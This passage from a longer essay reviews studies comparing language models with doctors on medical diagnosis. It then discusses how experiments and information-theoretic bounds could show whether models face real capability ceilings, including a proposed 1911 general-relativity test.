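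The records came from 76 patients in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors gave diagnoses from the text available at several moments, from triage, the quick assessment on arrival, to admission. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often the diagnosis was exactly right or very close:

| | o1 | Higher-scoring doctor | Lower-scoring doctor |
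|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

According to the medical reference service epocrates, the researchers said the model's lead was greatest where there was the least information. At admission, o1 was ahead of the better doctor by only two patients out of 76, which could easily be due to chance.

The change between triage and admission is more informative about limits than the comparison between o1 and the doctors. o1 got 25 patients wrong at triage and 14 wrong at admission. Its weights were the same, so at least 11 of the early errors disappeared once the record contained more information. The better doctor got 18 more patients right at admission than at triage. Much of what looked like poor diagnosis at triage was therefore due to missing information, which limited the doctors too.

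The researchers point out that they tested the model only on text and in only two specialties. The model was also no better than the older GPT-4 at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor must rule out even when unlikely. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the press release's references to emergency room decisions, because the model gave a second opinion and did not manage patients in real time.

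Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). His guess is reasonable, given how badly agents in LongDS-Bench lost track of long analyses. If he is right, the limit would be on reliability more than on medical knowledge.

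Both models date from 2024, and newer systems go further. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes software that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. On complex cases, it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The comparison slightly favors the software, since a general physician would normally refer such patients to a specialist.

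### Doctors working with a model

A model that diagnoses well doesn't automatically make its users better at diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

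The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the model helped the doctors so little when it outscored them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that the doctors may have written ineffective prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. The researchers had refined the prompt used to test GPT-4 alone beforehand, while the doctors had to write their own, so some of the gap may be due to the prompts.

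Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), used the same cases to test 70 doctors and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the system listed where they agreed, where they differed and what was wrong with each diagnosis. Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they consulted the model after giving their own answer, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The model alone averaged 87%.

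The same doctors scored 75% before consulting the model and 82% after, on the same cases, so part of the gain may come from seeing the cases a second time. But the doctors who saw the model's analysis first did at least as well without answering twice, so a second look probably isn't the whole explanation. In 8% of cases, though, doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted the model.

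Doctors' answers also influenced the model. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that when the doctor answered first, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model went first, all three matched in only 3% of cases. The models that gave an unknown language the grammar of its Japanese translations similarly relied too much on what was in the prompt.

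More recent trials show larger benefits. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed complex cases. They were right 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% without it, but GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time with AI, compared with 62.3% without it. In the kidney trial, as in Goh's, doctors using a model scored well below the model alone, so a model's ceiling can't be inferred from how well its users perform.

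### Members of the public

The gap is much wider when the user has no medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about everyday illnesses and emergencies. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose a course of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

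When the models received the whole scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases. The participants named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers, a lower rate than the control group's.

Information was lost both when participants described their symptoms and when they read the model's replies. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important facts. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Only about a third of the model's suggestions were correct, and participants often failed to pick out a relevant condition even when the model had suggested it.

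The scoring probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, which gave them fewer chances of a match than a model that listed several. The models were less accurate at choosing a course of action. On their own they got it right 56.3% of the time, so their limited ability partly explains why the people using them got it right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

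When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, the share of answers that named a relevant condition rose to 60.7%. The simulated patients' scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A system that does well with simulated patients may therefore do much worse with real ones.

A model can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's experimental system AMIE interviewed real patients who had come to a primary care practice with urgent concerns. Its diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the practice's doctors, although it could only chat by text and couldn't see medical records. The study was designed to test whether such interviews are workable and safe, so its comparison with doctors is imprecise.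 But it suggests that diagnosis by conversation doesn't always lead to the low scores seen in Britain.

### Familiar phrases

A model could score well on written cases by matching telltale phrases to diagnoses. For example, "livedo reticularis" names a skin pattern that points to a small group of diseases. Researchers can test for this kind of matching by rewording a case without changing its facts.

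Goh and colleagues had replaced such phrases with plain descriptions, in this instance "purple, red, lacy rash". GPT-4 scored 92% without the technical terms. The trial used only the reworded cases, so it can't show whether the original wording would have made the task easier.

In a more worrying example from Bean and colleagues, two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The researchers call this an extreme case. A single pair of messages can't show whether the difference came from the wording or from the randomness with which models choose their words, but repeating each message many times would.

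Exam scores were a poor predictor of how these conversations went. On MedQA, a collection of questions from medical licensing exams, some models scored above 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of their users identified. Some of that difference comes from the users, so it isn't a measure of pattern-matching, but it does show that a high exam score doesn't guarantee a model will help users identify a condition.

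### Trials in clinics

The largest of the recent trials, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether a language model improved patients' outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 facilities in Kenya between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the care there, to work with or without a model built into the medical record. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the range of uncertainty ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the effect was not statistically significant.

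This is weak evidence about the model's ability to diagnose. Treatment rarely failed even without the model, so perfect diagnoses could have prevented at most about two failures per hundred patients. Many common illnesses also get better regardless of the diagnosis.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports an earlier review of the advice itself, based on 1,469 records from 2024 at 16 Kenyan clinics. Doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the records. In 8.0%, the system had completely removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. A patient's outcome therefore depends on both the quality of the advice and which advice the clinician accepts.

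### Medical images

Text leaves out much of what a specialist sees. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study in which a program that read chest X-rays was better than 78% of 227 radiologists at ranking patients with a condition above those without it. The radiologists did not improve on average when they were given the program's results, because they gave those results too little weight. The results helped most when the radiologists were unsure and the program's confidence was high.

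The X-ray program isn't a general language model, so its success doesn't show that one could do the same. The kidney trial is stronger evidence, because its cases included images as well as text and GPT-5 outscored a group made up mostly of specialists. But we can't tell from an overall score how much GPT-5 got from the images and how much from the accompanying description.

Training on the right images can matter more than a model's size. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a small Google model with additional medical training. It beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images, and its smallest version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. As with the small model that caught up on SDABench, this suggests that the larger models fell short more because of their training data than because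 of the task's complexity.

### Broad training or medical training

On text, by contrast, general models seem to do better. In June 2026 Nature Medicine published a study by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and others in which general models outperformed two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on two standard tests. Reviewers objected that the questions were public, so the models might have trained on them, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

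In response, the researchers collected 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a private version of GPT at a New York hospital. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing their source. The general models averaged 3.62 (Gemini), 3.54 (GPT) and 3.52 (Claude), while the clinical tools averaged 3.24 (OpenEvidence) and 3.17 (UpToDate), according to the study's *Peer Review File*. All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

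These ratings are better evidence than the standard tests, but they also have weaknesses. Clinicians had chosen to ask a general chatbot these questions, so the questions may suit general chatbots. OpenEvidence scored especially low for clarity, which has little to do with medical knowledge. The company has demanded a retraction and alleges an undisclosed conflict of interest, while Oermann stands by the study. Spichak describes a later preprint in which OpenEvidence came out ahead, but OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out that study's data collection and paid the doctors who did the rating.

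Even if the result holds, it doesn't show that broad training is better than medical training. The clinical tools are also language models, combined with software that looks up medical sources, and the general models may be newer, larger or both. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes the same point about its own results, in which most medical models did no better than several general ones.

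The medical models' training data may matter too. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test on real clinical text, found that larger models consistently beat smaller ones. It attributes the weakness of many medical models partly to outdated base models and partly to training data that come mainly from published research instead of patients' records. The failures of models trained this way can't show how well a model would do after training on a large number of real cases.

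### When the right answer is uncertain

More cases would help less if the recorded diagnoses were wrong. A published case usually ends with a test result that confirms the diagnosis, but many ordinary patients recover or change doctors before anyone establishes what they had. If one recorded diagnosis in ten is wrong, even a perfect diagnostician will score only about 90% against the records.

The kind of mistakes in the training records affects what a model learns. If doctors occasionally write down the wrong disease at random, a model can still learn the right pattern, because the correct diagnoses outnumber the errors. If they nearly always mistake one rare disease for a common one, the model will learn that mistake, even from a thousand times as many records. Doctors who learn from those records, or from the colleagues who wrote them, will learn it too.

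Expert graders don't remove the problem entirely. In Goh's trial, their agreement measured by weighted kappa was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Bean's team combined lists from four doctors to set its standard for relevant conditions, which allows for reasonable disagreement but means that no single list was treated as correct.

Missing information and unreliable answers limit diagnosis by people as much as by models. This is a limit of the data, not of the complexity of what a model can learn, since a blood test or a later entry in the record can make the same case easy for the same model. The remaining mistakes, such as overlooking a dangerous condition or giving opposite advice to two similar patients, come from how a model uses information it already has. These studies don't show that such mistakes would persist after more training.

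## What evidence would establish a ceiling

To find out whether a model's mistakes would persist after more training, researchers need a claim specific enough for an experiment to refute. The claim must specify which models the ceiling applies to.

| Ceiling for | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One model | It keeps failing despite good prompts, more time and light further training | The same weights succeed under better conditions |
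| One training method | Errors stop falling well above the lowest possible rate as data, size and computation all grow, while another method succeeds on the same examples | The same method succeeds at a larger scale |
| Transformers | A proof that no transformer of practical size can do the task or learn it | One transformer that learns it |
| Any efficient learner | A proof that every efficient method fails, perhaps from a trusted assumption | Any efficient method that succeeds |

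Failed experiments give little support to a claim that no transformer can learn a task, because there is always another training recipe to try, and a single success would refute the claim. A proof would give stronger support. Chen, Peng and Wu prove a bound on chained lookups, but it covers only transformers of fixed depth and limited width that answer in one pass.

Because a claim about every efficient learner also covers people, it can't show that language models are less capable than they are.

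Anyone claiming a ceiling also has to state what the learner may use. For example, several small transformers failed to learn parity when they trained only on final answers, but similar ones learned it when they also trained on running totals.

### When nobody can be certain

Some tasks have a maximum score that no learner can exceed, because the available information doesn't fully determine the answer. Suppose a set of symptoms comes from disease A in 80% of patients and disease B in 20%, and nothing else distinguishes the patients. A doctor who always answers A is right 80% of the time. A doctor who answers B for a random fifth of the patients is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). No method can beat 80%, because A is the more likely disease for every patient.

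A model trained on a billion of these patients would still be wrong one time in five. Anyone who didn't know that the symptoms allow at most 80% accuracy could easily mistake its flat learning curve for a ceiling on complexity. A score of 95% on thousands of such patients would mean the model had information beyond the symptoms, perhaps from records of the same patients in its training data.

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, generalises this idea to any task in which a model produces text. Let X be the input and Y the right answer. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the input, measured in bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes on average. Majumdar defines the reliability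 ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

For the two diseases, it works out like this:

| What the doctor knows | Best possible accuracy | R* |
|---|---|---|
| The symptoms | 80% | 0 |
| The symptoms and a blood test that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.50 |
| The symptoms and a blood test that is always right | 100% | 1 |

R* is a share of information, so it can be zero even when accuracy is 80%. Every patient here has the same symptoms, so the symptoms can't be used to tell which disease a patient has.

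The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal can't add information to it. A model computes its output from the input, so the output can't contain more information about the right answer than the input did. This holds for models of any design and size.

Extra context can raise the bound and never lowers it. Majumdar divides the missing information into a resolvable part, which someone could in principle supply, and a subjective part, which has no fixed value. For example, further tests can supply the information missing from a diagnosis, but no document could establish which of two poems is the right one.

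The bound assumes that the model has no access to the missing context. But a model may have learned a company's policy or a fact about the world during training, and can then do better than the prompt alone would allow. Majumdar lists missing world knowledge as part of the context and also says that more training data can't overcome the ceiling. These two claims can't both be true of knowledge that training supplies.

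To calculate R*, researchers also need to know how often each answer is right for each input. They know this for artificial tasks but rarely for real ones. As indirect evidence, Majumdar points out that the top scores on most creative writing tests are close together and well below the maximum. Scores can also cluster because developers use similar methods, so this doesn't show that the next generation of models will score no higher.

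Majumdar further argues that the ceiling drops as answers get longer, because each wrong token can lead to others. In one step of the argument, Majumdar assumes that the chance of an error at each token is *at most* ε, and concludes that an answer of L tokens fails with a probability of *at least* 1 − e^(−εL). But a model that never makes an error satisfies the assumption and contradicts the conclusion. Even a corrected version would depend on how often a particular model makes errors, so it would describe a limit on that model's reliability, not a property of the task.

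None of this concerns complexity. Parity and a cipher with a fixed key both have an R* of 1, because the input string determines the answer. Majumdar acknowledges that such an answer can still be infeasible to compute. A convincing experiment should therefore use a task with an R* of 1, so that missing information in the input can't explain a failure.

### An experiment step by step

Chained lookups would make a good task. Each problem lists 200 names in random order, along with the name each one points to, and the links form a single loop. The model has to output the name that is k links from a given starting name.

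1. **Change one kind of complexity.** The list always has 200 names, so only the number of dependent steps, k, changes. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows why this matters. In its experiments, larger tasks generally needed more data, but in two of the three families the number of different symbols grew with the task, so the comparison couldn't separate the two effects.
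2. **Generate fresh problems.** A new random loop for every problem rules out contamination. The names and the wording stay the same, so the hard problems look as familiar as the easy ones.
3. **Prove that the examples are sufficient.** Suppose that someone can write the rule as a program of at most 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs that short. A program that is wrong more than 1% of the time fits m random examples with a probability below 0.99ᵐ. With about 70,000 examples, the chance that *any* such program fits them all is below 1%. A learner that found the shortest program to fit the examples would therefore almost certainly be at least 99% accurate. That search would take far too long in practice, but it proves that the data contain the answer.
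4. **Vary model size, data and computation separately.** Altabaa and colleagues gave every run the same number of training steps, whatever the number of examples. That makes it fair to compare amounts of data, but it leaves open whether longer training would have helped. Researchers should also record accuracy on the training examples. If it is low, training didn't find suitable weights. If it is high and accuracy on new problems is low, the model has memorised.
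5. **Vary what the training supplies.** Some runs should get only final answers, some should get every intermediate name, and some should start with short chains. A failure in the first group alone is a limit of that kind of training.
6. **Elicit the ability.** For large pretrained models, researchers should choose the best prompt on separate problems and test with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with a tool that runs code. They should also report pass@k, since a program can check the answers.
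7. **Compare with other learners.** A short program solves every length, and a person with a pencil can follow twenty links. If no other efficient learner could work out the rule from the same examples, a model's failure would say nothing special about language models.

### Levelling off or just slow

The hardest part is deciding when a learning curve has stopped falling. Suppose researchers deliberately mark 5% of the test answers wrong, so they know the lowest possible error rate. The invented error rates below follow two formulas, where n is the number of tenfold increases in data. The slow curve, 5 + 30 × 0.7ⁿ, eventually approaches the 5% floor, while the other, 11 + 24 × 0.6ⁿ, never gets below 11%.

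| Training examples | Slow improvement | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 100,000 | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| 1 million | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| 10 million | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| 100 million | 12.2% | 14.1% |
| 1 billion | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| 10 billion | 8.5% | 12.1% |

The two curves are practically identical at a million examples. On both, each tenfold increase in data helps less than the one before, so diminishing returns are not evidence of a ceiling. At 10 million examples the curves differ by 0.9 percentage points, and different random starting weights could easily shift a result by that much. The slow curve drops below 11% only at about 325 million examples. An experiment would need at least that many to rule out a plateau at 11%, and it still couldn't rule out one at 7%.

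A test for a ceiling has to increase model size along with the data. In Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, the loss of a fixed-size model levels off above the irreducible loss however much data it gets, because the term for model size doesn't shrink. A plateau that drops with every larger model is therefore not a ceiling. Majumdar derives a version of the law in which only the scarcer of the two resources matters, so a test would still have to increase both.

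Real curves can also be less smooth than these. Yao and colleagues' results on four-step questions, for example, jumped suddenly. A flat stretch therefore shows only that a method has failed so far. To predict that it will keep failing, researchers need an argument for how much data it would take to succeed, like the correlation argument for hidden parities.

### Rules with a known outcome

A failure is more convincing if the same set-up gives the expected results on rules that researchers already understand. Three such rules each take a random string of 128 bits and depend on a secret of 128 bits:

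- **A cipher.** The secret is the key to AES, a standard encryption method, and the answer is the first bit of the encrypted string. Every model should stay at 50%.
- **A hidden majority.** The secret selects some of the positions, and the answer is whether most of the bits there are 1. Ordinary training should succeed.
- **A hidden parity.** The secret again selects positions, but the answer is the parity of the bits there. Training on final answers should fail, and training on running totals should succeed.

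By the same reasoning, about 9,300 examples are enough to identify any of the three secrets, or an alternative that is right at least 99% of the time. The AES program is longer than the other two, but it is public, so the learner only has to find the key.

The rules differ in how much a partly right guess at the rule improves predictions. If the hidden majority uses 64 positions, each selected bit agrees with the answer about 55% of the time, and each unselected bit agrees 50% of the time. Ten thousand examples are enough to detect the difference. In the parity and the cipher, no single bit helps predict the answer.

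If a model did well on the cipher task, the most likely explanation would be that the key had leaked into its training data. The alternative, a serious weakness in AES, would be a much bigger discovery than any finding about language models. If a model failed on the majority task, the researchers should look for a mistake in their training before claiming a ceiling on any other task. If the model had a tool that runs code, the parity task should become easy, because a program can solve the equations by elimination, but accuracy on the cipher task should stay at 50%.

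### Training on what people knew in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of scientific discovery, which is more ambitious than the tests using secret keys or loops of names. In his test, reported in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence.

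Hassabis and Zahavy, who work at the same company, disagree about what to expect. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis reasons that most things in nature have a stable structure, which suggests a pattern that a neural network could learn. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy argues that general relativity required a leap to a new explanation when there was little observational data to learn from, and that language models have no mechanism for such leaps.

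Observations were scarce. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's law, but a small change to the law could also explain that. Einstein also had a contradiction to work from, because Newton's gravity acts instantly and special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. A model could in principle reason from the same contradiction. It would also have help from Einstein's earlier work. By 1911 he had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had predicted that gravity bends light.

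Several teams have trained models on historical text, though none is close to passing this test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They compared it with other models on easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Score |
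|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

On harder questions from the same collection, TypewriterLM scored 28%. Some questions assume modern knowledge, which puts models trained on older text at a disadvantage. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) compared Talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web text. They found that removing such questions roughly halved the gap between the two models.

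The shortage of text is severe. TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens are about 4% of the 1.4 trillion in the earlier scaling-law example, and the Royal Society's scientific papers make up only 0.13% of them. Much of the physics and mathematics that Einstein relied on appeared in German, French or Italian, so an English collection leaves it out. Scanning errors also make the remaining text less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of human transcriptions, or about 70% after simple cleaning. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion historical tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the models that solved open problems in 2026.

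Failure would therefore show very little at present. To make it informative, researchers could first ask the model to solve physics problems from textbooks of the period. If it can't, its failure on general relativity has a simpler explanation than an inability to make leaps. Nearly every physicist of 1911 would also have failed the general relativity test, so instead of starting there, researchers could use a series of discoveries of varying difficulty. Levine and colleagues suggest a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

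Success would be much stronger evidence if no later knowledge had reached the model. Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, yet the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later knowledge can also enter when developers train a model to hold a conversation. Talkie's training used judgements from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus wrote the instructions for some of TypewriterLM's training examples. The examiner can also reveal the answer, since asking whether gravity might be the curvature of space supplies most of the idea.

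*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1911 isn't a substitute, because it doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggested instead testing a modern model on a discovery made after its training data ends. This allows researchers to use the strongest models and leaves them less to filter out. The mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 were a similar test, with the advantage that a computer could check the proofs. By contrast, astronomers couldn't confirm Einstein's prediction of how much the sun bends light until the solar eclipse of 1919.
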